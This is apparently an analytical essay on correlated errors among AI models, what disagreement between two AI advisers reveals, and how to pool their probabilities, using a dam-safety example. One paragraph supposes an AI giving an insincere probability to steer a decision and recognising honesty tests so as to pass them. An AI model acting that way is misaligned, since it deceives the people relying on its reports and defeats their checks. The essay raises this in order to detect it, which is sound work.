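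Shared errors also limit the accuracy of a majority vote. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer.

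The models' average score was about 0.75. If their mistakes had been independent, a vote of 15 such models would have been right about 98% of the time. The actual vote beat the average model by about ten points, less than half the gain that independent mistakes would have allowed. It lost to Gemini partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave two models that scored below 0.6 the same weight as the rest. The comparison also favours the best model because nobody had to pick it before seeing the results.

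All 15 models got the same five questions wrong. One was about a resolution whose text the models hadn't been given, and another depended on a disputed doctrine about when the law begins to protect a life. More capable models might still get the first wrong without the text, and their answers to the second may be marked wrong because they follow a different school of thought.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models answered more like models of similar ability than like models from the same company. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they grouped the models by raw agreement, and two models that each answer about 90% of the questions correctly must give the same answer to most of them. The grouping is therefore weak evidence that ability matters more than origin.

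Researchers sometimes express the cost of correlated errors as a number of *effective votes*. If n models have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine leading models judged how pairs of sentences relate, and together they were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. The best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 points on one dataset and 2.5 on another, and trailed it by 0.2 on a third. According to *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026), even ideal weighting of those nine judges would close at most about 11% of the gap between their reliability and that of an independent panel.

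In *SynthAVE* (2026), a system for labelling products in online shops, however, a panel of 21 combinations of model and prompt beat each individual judge, even though it was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. Chen similarly found that combining models works best when they are about equally good and fail on different questions.

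### Forecasts from identical evidence

Forecasting is closer to the dam owner's problem than a multiple-choice test with known answers, because the models must give a probability before anyone knows the outcome.

The models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* received the same news and market prices, but their forecasts differed substantially. Forecasts from Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout, two models from the same family, were further apart than those of almost any other pair, with an average distance of 0.43. For an event with two outcomes, that is a gap of about 30 percentage points if the distance counts the probabilities of both outcomes. The forecasts from versions of GPT-5 were much closer to one another.

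Part of any such gap is noise. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) reran one small forecasting system with different random choices when it generated its answers. Its probabilities changed by six percentage points on average, and 12% of its forecasts switched between "yes" and "no". Larger models may vary less, but a five-point gap between two systems could easily disappear if we ran them again, while a 30-point gap is unlikely to be noise alone.

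Vague evidence could also cause disagreement, and *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) tested this with companies' earnings calls. Models from seven providers scored the same transcripts on thirteen measures. The spread between the models' scores had no significant relation to any of five later outcomes, including the spread of analysts' forecasts and trading volume. We would expect an ambiguous call to make financial analysts and investors disagree more too, so much of the disagreement between the models seems to come from the models themselves.

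Headline disagreement rates need to be interpreted as carefully as agreement rates. In Lenz Research's *Beyond Benchmarks*, five leading models rated 1,000 claims that users had sent to a fact-checking site, and they disagreed on 63% of them. Unanimity among five is a strict test, because even if each model independently gave the usual verdict 82% of the time, all five would match on only about 37% of claims.

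Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, concluded that separately built forecasters behave like one. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each gave probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, without searching for information. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. But Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so every model's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who picked numbers between 0 and 1 at random would have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models think alike.

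Spiro's better evidence is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", on average by between 7 and 14 percentage points. Systems can share a bias like this and still disagree widely. If one system gives an event a probability of 0.6, another gives it 0.9, and it doesn't happen, their estimates were 30 points apart and both were too high.

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) argues that giving every forecaster the same evidence makes such shared errors more likely, because any misleading evidence affects them all. It recommends giving each forecaster some evidence that the others don't see. For the dam, that could mean withholding the old inspection reports from one system at first, though their absence would then also affect its answer.

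### Whether internal representations converge

Systems could be growing more alike internally even while their forecasts differ. A neural network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and gives similar lists to inputs it treats as similar. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from pictures and another from text. The name alludes to Plato's idea of a single reality behind appearances.

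Researchers test the hypothesis with pictures and their captions. A *local* measure finds the ten pictures that a vision model places closest to a given picture, then counts how many of their captions are among the ten that a language model places closest to the given picture's caption. *Global* measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Huh and colleagues reported that both kinds of score rose with the models' ability.

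In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that network size alone can raise similarity scores. Larger networks use longer lists of numbers, which can produce higher global scores even for unrelated data. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers, so a larger network has more chances to match by luck. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer belonged to the pictures, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

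They applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and 1,024 captioned pictures. The correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one standard global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for the local measure. They concluded that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but not in how far apart they place things.

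*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once, because the local measure used only which inputs were neighbours, while the global ones also used distances. The researchers therefore built a global measure without distances. For each model, they found the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also rose with ability after the correction. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, agreement fell to about 35% of its original level under a loose requirement and below 6% under a stricter one. Local agreement fell almost as fast.

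In October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues replied to both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They found that about 88% of the shared links joined an input to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' global measure mostly repeated a local one. They also argued that Gröger and colleagues' correction could remove a real trend, because it adjusts the best score over all pairs of layers. In one family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the global measure's trend with model size kept its direction. It is therefore still unclear whether representations converge globally.

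Another 2026 study, *Back into Plato's Cave*, had questioned even the local result, because the overlap between neighbours falls sharply on larger collections of pictures. Shi and colleagues attribute this at least partly to the test getting harder as the collection grows, since ten neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 pictures but only 0.01% of 100,000.

Two systems could converge fully in this way and still disagree about the dam. Both could place seepage reports close to reports of cracked walls, yet give this wall probabilities of 0.6 and 0.14. The measures compare how systems arrange what they know, which doesn't by itself determine how likely they think a particular claim is.

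### A shared world, shared training or copying

The simplest explanation of convergence is that capable systems are learning about the same world. This accounts well for their growing agreement on right answers. The local match between vision and language models also supports it, because some of those vision models learned from pictures without any text, although people still chose what to photograph and how to describe it.

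A shared world explains shared mistakes less well than shared correct answers. It can explain them when a question is misleading, the answer key is wrong or a necessary document is missing. But it doesn't explain why systems would err in the same direction on open questions. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026), every model tested expected scientific advances to become public later than they did. The typical error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to more than two years for GPT-4o.

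Shared training data and methods are a more natural explanation for errors like these. Most developers use large parts of the same internet, and text written before a period of rapid progress could make any reader expect slower progress. Goel and colleagues found that the trend towards similar mistakes was stronger in models trained to follow instructions, which suggests that later stages of training contribute to it. They also found signs that changing a model's basic design might not be enough to make its mistakes different. Spiro noticed that, before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters had erred on much the same topics as the models, so the models may have learned some of their biases from people. But that comparison covered only five topics.

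Models do not share every fault, though. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven models' probability estimates obeyed the laws of probability. For example, the probability of a flood should equal the average of its probabilities with and without heavy rain, weighted by how likely heavy rain is. Several models broke this rule in ways that persisted when the researchers reworded the questions, but the models' errors had no common direction. This suggests that the errors came from something particular to each model's training.

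The third explanation is copying, in which one developer trains a model on another model's outputs, a practice called *distillation*. Copying should produce unusually close matches between particular models, and Kim and colleagues found one such match. Google's text-unicorn and the company Writer's palmyra-x-v3 both missed about 22% of the test questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Two Llama models with a known common origin matched on 97% of the questions they both missed. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the Google and Writer models, but unrelated training is very unlikely to produce such a close match.

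One suspicious pair can't explain an average of 60% across almost 2,500 pairs, but more widespread copying might explain part of it. Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers to reduce this problem, but a company could still have trained its model on a competitor's answers. Copying may spread some traits more easily than others. In the experiments on subliminal learning, hidden preferences passed mainly between models with the same starting weights, which separately built systems don't have. A student model can learn ordinary wrong answers without sharing those weights, because it can learn them directly from what its teacher writes.

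On this evidence, a shared world probably explains most of the growing agreement on right answers, while shared training explains more of the agreement on wrong ones. Researchers can't yet measure how much each contributes, because they are comparing finished models whose training data are mostly secret. They could test this directly by training two capable models on separate collections of text, with no AI-written material in either. If the two still chose the same wrong options, the questions or the world would be responsible. Researchers could also check for copying by planting distinctive false claims in one developer's data and looking for them in other developers' models.

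The three explanations lead to different expectations about superintelligent systems. If the shared world matters most, such systems should increasingly agree on whatever the evidence can settle. If shared training matters most, they could also keep the same blind spots for as long as their developers rely on the same text and methods. Systems that learned mainly from their own experiments might lose those blind spots or acquire different ones. For example, two systems that learned about old dams from the same handbooks could both estimate a 0.14 chance of a crack in the wall, and both be too low because the handbooks understate the danger of that design.

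## What an outside observer can infer from a disagreement

Researchers who compare AI systems usually know the right answers to their test questions, but the dam's owner has only two reports about the wall. The owner has to work out what the difference between them shows about the systems and the crack.

### What disagreement proves without an answer key

Suppose two systems answer the same 100 questions, each with one right answer, and give different answers to 20 of them. At least one system is wrong on each of those 20, so their error rates add up to at least 20%, and at least one system must have an error rate of 10% or more. This reasoning doesn't depend on how the systems work, so it applies to superintelligent systems too.

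For yes-or-no questions we can be more exact, because exactly one system is wrong whenever they disagree:

average error rate = disagreement rate / 2 + rate at which both are wrong

An observer can count how often two systems disagree but not how often both are wrong. If they agree on everything, their error rate could still be anything from 0 to 100%. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) uses this asymmetry to design alarms that go off when no possible answer key would let every system reach the accuracy the user requires.

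Such an alarm can work even from totals alone. If one system calls 30 of 100 walls cracked and another calls 50 cracked, they must disagree on at least 20. In one of Corrada-Emmanuel's examples, a human panel and GPT-4 each judged 25 pairs of chatbot answers. The panel preferred the first answer 5 times, preferred the second 10 times, and declared 10 ties. GPT-4's totals were 4, 18 and 3. If both graders were right on at least a share x of each kind of pair (first answer better, second better, or tie), there could be at most 4/x, 10/x and 3/x pairs of those kinds. These have to add up to at least 25, so x can be at most 17/25, or 68%. The paper puts this maximum at about 46%, but that must be a mistake, because an answer key with totals of 6, 14 and 5 would let both graders reach at least 60% on every kind.

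An observer can also catch some shared errors. A system that accepts both "the wall is cracked" and "the wall is sound" must be wrong about one of them, and if two systems both accept both claims, they share that error. Gorbett and colleagues applied this check to three sets of questions about short texts. Without using the correct answers, they proved that at least 2% to 11% of the claims a typical pair of models both accepted were false. The actual share was 8% to 37%. The check misses every case in which both systems accept the false claim and consistently reject the true one. More capable systems should contradict themselves less, so the check would probably reveal little about superintelligent ones.

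One system might assign a claim a probability of 0.6 while the other assigns it 0.14. If the evidence makes exactly one probability rational, at least one system is off by 0.23 or more, half the gap. If permissivism is true, meaning the same evidence can make more than one probability rational, both numbers could be rational.

### When the observer knows how reliable the systems are

A track record makes it possible to say more. The table gives four cases for yes-or-no questions.

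| Reliability of the two systems | Both wrong together | They disagree on | When they disagree | When they agree, they are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95%, independent errors | 0.25% | 9.5% | Each is right half the time | 99.7% |
| 95% and 95%, correlated errors | 4% | 2% | Each is right half the time | 95.9% |
| 99% and 90%, independent errors | 0.1% | 10.8% | The better one is right 92% of the time | 99.9% |
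| 99% and 90%, correlated errors | 0.5% | 10% | The better one is right 95% of the time | 99.4% |

In the third case, the weaker system alone is wrong on 9.9% of questions (99% × 10%), and the better system alone is wrong on 0.9% (1% × 90%). The better system is therefore right in about 92% of disagreements (9.9 / 10.8).

The second case is the most worrying. Agreement between two systems that are each right 95% of the time raises the owner's confidence by less than one percentage point over a single system's answer. Separately built models tend to make correlated errors, so the cases that assume independent errors are too optimistic. But when one system is better than the other, correlated errors make the better system's answer more trustworthy in a disagreement, because some of its mistakes now occur on questions where the two agree.

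When two equally reliable systems disagree about whether a wall is cracked, the probability of a crack can be far from 50%. Suppose one wall in 100 is cracked, and each system is right 95% of the time on cracked and sound walls alike. If one reports a crack and the other doesn't, their reports cancel out and the probability of a crack is still 1%. The system that called the wall sound is therefore right in 99% of such disagreements. Each system is the one that says "sound" about half the time they disagree, so over many walls each is right in about half of the disagreements.

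The owner also needs reliability figures for questions like this one. One system might be 99% reliable overall but only 60% reliable on old dams, while another is 90% reliable overall and 80% reliable on old dams. If their errors on old dams are independent, the second system is right in about 73% of the cases where they disagree about an old dam.

### Disagreement as an estimate of error

An observer who doesn't know how often two systems have been right in the past might try to estimate their error rate from how often they disagree. If two networks are each wrong on a share ε of questions, their disagreement rate could be anything from 0 to 2ε. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the rate was often close to ε.

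Researchers trained pairs of image-recognition networks on the same pictures and changed only the starting weights or the training order. In one experiment, networks with different training orders got 33.5% of new pictures wrong on average and disagreed on 30.2%. When only the starting weights differed, the figures were 33.7% and 30.7%. Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal had already noticed that the disagreement rate was close to the error rate in networks trained on separate sets of data. This was more surprising in networks trained on identical data, because we might expect them to make nearly all the same mistakes.

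Jiang and colleagues proved that the two rates are equal, on average over training runs, if the networks are calibrated as a group. Applied to dams, this would mean that if 80% of retrained networks call certain walls cracked, then 80% of those walls are cracked. Two networks picked at random will disagree about such a wall with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The truth behaves like one more network's vote, because 80% of these walls are cracked and the rest are sound. The chance that one network is wrong is therefore also 0.32.

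This condition requires a particular amount of shared error. By the formula for yes-or-no questions, disagreement equals the average error rate only if both networks are wrong together half as often as they disagree. Fine-tuned language models can be far from meeting this requirement. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments with different seeds, the models were wrong on 14.9% of yes-or-no questions but disagreed on only 5.2%, so two runs must have been wrong together on about 12.3%. An observer who used the disagreement rate as an estimate of the error rate would have underestimated it by almost a factor of three. On the task of choosing the more likely cause or effect, the models disagreed more often than they were wrong, at 32.4% against 26.8%.

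Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, pointed out that the argument is circular as a practical method. Checking the calibration condition requires the right answers, and an observer who has those can measure the error directly. Kirsch and Gal also trained 25 image networks and found that the group's calibration got worse as its members disagreed more, which is when an estimate of the error matters most. Calibration was worse still on pictures from a different source.

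However, the error rate in Jiang and colleagues' tests still rose almost in a straight line with disagreement. The pattern is therefore real, but the calibration theorem doesn't fully explain it, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledged the circularity. On unfamiliar data, the pattern held roughly for many combinations of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, but not for pretrained networks that learned from photographs and then classified sketches.

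### What disagreement reveals about language models

There is less reason to expect language models' disagreement rate to match their error rate when the models are built separately than when they come from repeated runs of one training procedure. Their disagreement rate can still help an observer rank tasks by difficulty. In *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), three models inferred people's ethnicity from their names in eight settings. Ranking the settings by how often the models agreed gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

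High agreement can nevertheless overstate accuracy. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on diagnosing why students had gone wrong in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. The models' agreement with one another, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the final human labels was only 0.52 to 0.60. Errors in the human labels may explain part of this gap, since the two human raters had at first agreed with each other less than the models did. But the models also tended to err in the same direction.

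Disagreement can also help identify which answers are wrong. Researchers often measure a warning signal by the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of several models with repeated answers from one model. On a set of factual questions, adding the other models' answers to the repeated ones raised this figure from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o, and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The improvement came partly from cases where one model kept repeating a wrong answer and the others answered differently. The signal was much weaker for summaries, because two good summaries can differ.

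*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) instead measured how much probability a second model assigned to the first model's answer. On a broad multiple-choice test, this signal scored 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model didn't need to be stronger, but on some other questions the first model's own uncertainty was at least as useful.

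These signals are useful but miss many errors. When Gorbett and colleagues read two models' judgments from their internal activity, disagreement exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors, because the other model made the rest too. If more capable systems share more of their errors, disagreement between superintelligent systems may expose an even smaller fraction.

### The argument that language models can't really disagree

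Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that divergence between language models provides no evidence about the world. The paper is a draft, with a note that its citations still need checking, but it makes the most direct case against drawing conclusions from such divergence.

Konigsberg points out that Aumann's theorem applies to beliefs about states of the world, whereas a language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. The model might write that there is a 70% chance of rain because those words are a likely continuation of the text, without assigning rain a probability of 0.7. If it changes its answer after reading another model's reply, its input has changed, but on this view it had no belief to revise.

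Konigsberg argues that two language models given the same prompt, unlike Aumann's reasoners, have made no separate observations. Their answers differ because of how developers built them or because of random choices in generating text. Konigsberg calls this *pseudo-disagreement* and concludes that we can learn about the models from it, but not about the question we asked them.

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable models are coherent enough that we can predict their behaviour by attributing beliefs to them, but it leaves the philosophical question open. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) criticises arguments meant to debunk the idea that language models have minds.

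But Konigsberg's conclusion doesn't follow even if the models have no beliefs. Konigsberg compares their internal representations to a thermometer, which tracks temperature without believing that it is cold. Suppose two thermometers in the same place read 10 and 20 degrees. At least one must be wrong by 5 degrees or more, and anyone relying on one of them should become less sure of the temperature. A reading is evidence because it tends to vary with the temperature, whether or not the instrument believes anything.

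The same is true of AI systems with known error rates. An owner who has only the 99% reliable system's answer about the wall should be 99% confident in it. That confidence should fall to about 92% if an independent 90% reliable system disagrees, and rise to 99.9% if the second system agrees.

Konigsberg accepts that widespread divergence can be a sign that a question is difficult or ambiguous, but treats this as a fact about the models and their input. This concession undermines most of the conclusion, because if a system often gets difficult questions wrong, learning that a question is difficult should make the owner less confident in its answer. The results on ethnicity and factual questions show that divergence carries this kind of information.

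The claim about private information is also too strong. If one model learned from inspection records that another never received, it has evidence the other lacks, even though that evidence is stored in the first model's weights and not in a list of observations.

Konigsberg is right about the narrower case of two random answers from the same model. They don't provide two separate pieces of evidence about the wall, and someone who already knew how often the model says "cracked" would learn nothing from another sample. Konigsberg is also right that agreement between models with similar training is not independent confirmation. But the argument covers only language models that generate text one token at a time. Konigsberg says that systems with explicit models of the world or calibrated Bayesian estimates may need separate treatment, and a superintelligent system could be one of these.

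### Finding the cause of a disagreement

The owner will learn more from a disagreement after finding out what caused it. It makes sense to start with the causes that are easiest to check. Several causes may contribute at once, so the owner should record how much each test reduces the disagreement.

The owner can first check whether random sampling explains the disagreement by running each system 20 times on the same file, in a fresh session each time. If one system's answers range from 0.5 to 0.7 and the other's from 0.08 to 0.2, sampling doesn't explain the gap. Stable answers can still be wrong. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that more than 68% of one class of confident errors persisted when researchers sampled ten answers.

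The systems may also have understood the question differently. "Hidden crack" could mean any crack at all or only one that weakens the wall. The owner can define the term, ask the question in several ways, and check that each system's probabilities for "crack" and "no crack" add up to one. The owner can also ask a few engineers what they think the question means. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how 13 models and human readers labelled texts, and found that the models disagreed with one another far more on texts that the humans also disagreed about.

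To test for unequal evidence, the owner should first check that both systems received the whole file and had the same search tools. Each system can then list the facts outside the file that most affected its answer, and the owner can give those facts to the other. The owner should leave out the first system's probability, because the second might just move towards it. If the gap closes, the systems had different evidence. If it doesn't, they may still have learned different things in training that neither can list.

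When the file calls for long calculations, the systems may disagree because one spent more time reasoning than the other. The owner can give both the same computing budget, then increase it to four and then sixteen times the original amount. If the gap between their answers shrinks steadily, that suggests at least one system hadn't finished working out what the file implies. The owner has to measure how much reasoning the systems actually do, since *Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that models keep reasoning when told not to.

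If the gap remains, the systems probably have different priors. The owner can ask fresh copies for a probability before they see the file, then show them the documents one at a time. For the dam systems, this would show that their different starting odds account for the whole gap. If they had started at the same odds and moved apart at the seepage reading, they would be disagreeing about what the reading means. The owner could then test the gauge on walls whose condition is already known.

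Different values can lead the systems to recommend different actions. The owner should ask each system for its probability and its recommendation separately, then give both the same figures for the losses from draining the reservoir and from a collapse. If their probabilities were already close and their recommendations now match, they had disagreed about how bad a collapse would be.

The hardest cause to rule out is an insincere report. A system with the goal of draining the reservoir might report 0.6 when its estimate is 0.14. The owner can test for this by including walls whose condition is known from drilling, without telling the system which ones. The owner can also ask about the same wall in a setting where nobody will act on the answer. If the estimate then falls from 0.6 to 0.2, the system may have been trying to influence the decision. A superintelligent system might recognise either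 test and answer consistently, so passing them would be weak evidence of honesty.

### Scoring the cases where the systems differ

Once the owner knows that two systems have different priors, the next step is to find out which prior fits the world better. The most efficient way is to compare the systems' scores on past cases where their probabilities differed. Two systems that give the same probability get the same score, so those cases can't show which is better, and including them may hide a large difference.

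Suppose the systems assessed 1,000 walls and gave the same probability for 950 of them. For the other 50, the first system gave 0.6 and the second gave 0.14. If 60% of those 50 walls turn out to be cracked, the first system's average squared error on them is 0.24 and the second's is about 0.45. Over all 1,000 walls, their average errors differ by only about 0.01, which would be easy to dismiss.

A few cases can be enough to tell which rate is more likely. If inspectors open ten of the 50 walls and find six with cracks, that result is about 290 times as likely if the true rate is 0.6 as if it is 0.14. If they find only one, the evidence favours 0.14 by about 230 to 1. These figures assume the walls are independent, which they wouldn't be if one contractor had used the same bad concrete in all of them.

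Both systems can also be wrong on these cases, even if each is calibrated overall. Suppose half of all walls are cracked and the two systems saw different, independent pieces of evidence. One system's evidence favoured a crack by 3:2, so it forecast 0.6. The other's favoured no crack by 6:1, so it forecast 0.14. Together the evidence gives odds of 1:4 on a crack, so about 20% of such walls are cracked. A share between the two forecasts is therefore a sign that each system lacks evidence the other has, and that the owner should go back to the test for unequal evidence. Calibration as strict as Dawid's would rule out such a pattern lasting.

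The owner has to choose the cases before learning the outcomes, or they could easily pick ones that favour the system they prefer. The cases also have to be similar to the wall in question. Two superintelligent systems might disagree about very few walls, and those could be unusual ones that nobody has opened. The owner would then learn more from opening one of them than from checking hundreds on which the systems agree.

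## How to decide when capable advisers disagree

The owner may have to decide before anyone can open the wall, with two conflicting reports and no way to check either. Much of the philosophical advice about disagreement is for *peers*, people who have the same evidence and are equally good at interpreting it. An owner who can't follow the systems' calculations is like a juror listening to two engineers contradict each other, not a peer of either system.

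### A layperson facing two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably trust one expert over another. Scientists can judge a colleague partly by their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no such opinions or doesn't trust them. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* says a novice can choose by assessing the question itself or by assessing how reliable the experts are. Goldman and later philosophers chose to assess the experts' reliability because experts' training gives them such an advantage over novices in assessing the question.

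Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to choose between experts: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, assessments by people qualified to judge the experts, signs of bias, and track records. Some of these lose most of their value when both advisers are far beyond human understanding.

It is hard for a novice to judge even human experts by their arguments, because the novice often can't tell whether the premises are true or how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks a novice can still learn something when one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered. But quick and smooth replies may only reflect practice at debating. A superintelligent system could probably give a plausible reply to any objection even when it was wrong, so its replies would be very weak evidence that it was right.

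The number of experts on each side matters only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose system X reports that a wall is sound, and that it is nine times as likely to report this if the wall is sound as if it is cracked. Starting from even odds, the owner moves to 9:1, or 0.9. If system Y then agrees, the owner should multiply the odds by

(chance that Y agrees if X is right) / (chance that Y agrees if X is wrong)

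If Y blindly copies X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the owner's probability that X is right stays at 0.9. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds no evidence even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time, provided Y is just as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right. If Y agrees 90% of the time when X is right and 45% of the time when X is wrong, agreement is twice as likely when X is right, and it raises the owner's probability to about 0.95.

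Separately built models often make the same mistakes, which is one reason majority votes among them have improved accuracy less than independent votes would. Y's agreement with X is stronger evidence if Y works from the original file without seeing X's report. It can still be useful evidence if Y reads the report and looks for objections X missed, as long as Y would have disagreed if it had found a good one.

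Outside assessments are less helpful when the advisers are superintelligent systems. No human could certify the systems' reasoning directly, and AI graders tend to favour models that resemble them. Engineers could still certify simpler things, such as what data each system received and how its developer tested it.

Evidence of bias remains useful because a novice can often find it without understanding the subject. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The owner can find out who built each system and whether that company also sells dam repairs, but it is much harder to find out what the system itself is trying to achieve.

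Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. They also remain more useful than other kinds of evidence when the advisers are far more capable than the person judging them. In 2000, most people couldn't have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a car's owner can tell that a mechanic has fixed it without knowing how. Because we need only to recognise the outcome, this works even if the adviser's method is incomprehensible. But it doesn't help with questions whose answers never become visible, and a good record on ordinary problems may not carry over to an unusual one.

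### Conciliation and steadfastness

The advice for peers could still apply to the two systems themselves. David Christensen and Adam Elga defend *conciliation*, the view that you should move towards the opinion of a peer who disagrees with you. In Christensen's example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out each person's share of a restaurant bill. One gets $43 and the other $45. Neither has any reason beyond the disputed calculation to think the other made the mistake, so both should become much less confident.

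Thomas Kelly defends a more *steadfast* view. If one friend has added up the bill correctly, the figures on it still support that friend's answer, and giving both answers equal weight ignores this. But the friend who made the mistake will also feel entitled to stand firm.

Conciliation seems right for two systems when an error in a long calculation could explain their disagreement. It is less compelling when they know they started from different priors, because each could then have predicted the other's answer even if neither had made a mistake.

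The owner should collect both answers before the systems see each other's. If the systems start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 and then average them, both will report 0.75. An owner who sees only the final reports might take the agreement as confirmation, although the second report adds no information to the first.

### Three ways to combine two probabilities

Suppose contractors have repaired the wall of another dam, whose reservoir is empty. One system puts the probability that the wall is now sound at 0.9, and the other at 0.6. There are several ways to *pool* these numbers, or combine them into one.

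| Pooling rule | Calculation | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 | 0.75 |
| Take the geometric average of the odds | √(9 × 1.5) ≈ 3.67 | 0.79 |
| Multiply the odds | 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 | 0.93 |

The plain average suits an owner who thinks one system has interpreted the file correctly but has no idea which. If a good track record makes the first system 70% likely to be the right one, the owner can use a weighted average, which gives 0.81.

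The geometric average works better when more evidence is coming, because the order of pooling and updating doesn't change the result. Suppose both systems then learn of a test result that is three times as likely if the wall is sound. Their odds become 27:1 and 4.5:1, which have a geometric average of 11:1. Pooling first and then multiplying by 3 also gives 11:1. The plain average gives about 0.89 if the systems update first and 0.90 if the owner pools first. However, the geometric average lets a single adviser who reports a probability of exactly 0 override everyone else.

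Multiplying the odds is correct if the systems started at even odds and then saw independent evidence. If they started from some other shared prior, each system's odds already include it, so we have to divide by it once:

pooled odds = first odds × second odds / prior odds

Suppose 80% of walls are sound after this kind of repair, so the prior odds are 4:1. The pooled odds are then 13.5/4, or about 3.4:1, a probability of 0.77. The result is now below 0.8 because the second system's evidence lowered the probability that the wall is sound from 0.8 to 0.6.

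If both systems read the same file, multiplying their odds counts the evidence twice. Two systems that agreed on 0.9, or odds of 9:1, would give pooled odds of 81:1, or nearly 0.99, even though the second had seen nothing new. Either kind of average would correctly stay at 0.9. But if both systems had started at even odds and reached 0.9 from independent evidence, 0.99 would be right and the averages would be too low.

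Real advisers usually share some of their evidence, so the best answer is often between averaging their odds and multiplying them. One method is to raise the geometric average of the odds to a power. A power of 1 leaves the average unchanged, and for two systems a power of 2 gives the product of their odds. In this example, a power of 1.5 gives 0.88. Forecasters call this *extremizing*, and Neyman calculates suggested amounts for groups of different sizes. For two systems that have read only the same file, an average is the safer choice.

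### When the disagreement affects the decision

The owner doesn't need to know the exact probability to decide whether to refill the reservoir. Suppose refilling gains 1 unit if the wall is sound and loses 4 if it isn't, while leaving the reservoir empty gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that the wall is sound, the expected gain from refilling is

p − 4 × (1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. In general, the threshold is the possible loss divided by the sum of the possible loss and gain.

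The two systems' estimates fall on opposite sides of this threshold, and so do the results of the pooling rules. The owner would leave the reservoir empty under either unweighted average (0.75 or 0.79) but refill it if the odds were multiplied. The owner therefore has to find out how much evidence the systems share before choosing a rule.

If the systems had given 0.95 and 0.85, their disagreement wouldn't affect the decision, because every average of those numbers is above 0.8. But when the systems have independent evidence, combining it can reverse a recommendation they share. Suppose both start at even odds and each arrives at 0.7 from independent evidence. Each would advise against refilling, but their combined evidence gives odds of about 5.4:1, or a probability of 0.84, which favours it. The owner should therefore ask what each system has seen even when their recommendations match.

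More evidence is worth gathering only if it could change the decision. If the probability that the wall is sound is 0.75, the owner would leave the reservoir empty and gain nothing. A perfect test would let the owner refill it whenever the wall was sound, for an expected gain of 0.75, which is the most any test could be worth. A test that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the wall is sound, is worth about 0.58. A test that is right less than about 57% of the time is worth nothing, because even a favourable result would leave the probability below the 0.8 needed to justify refilling.

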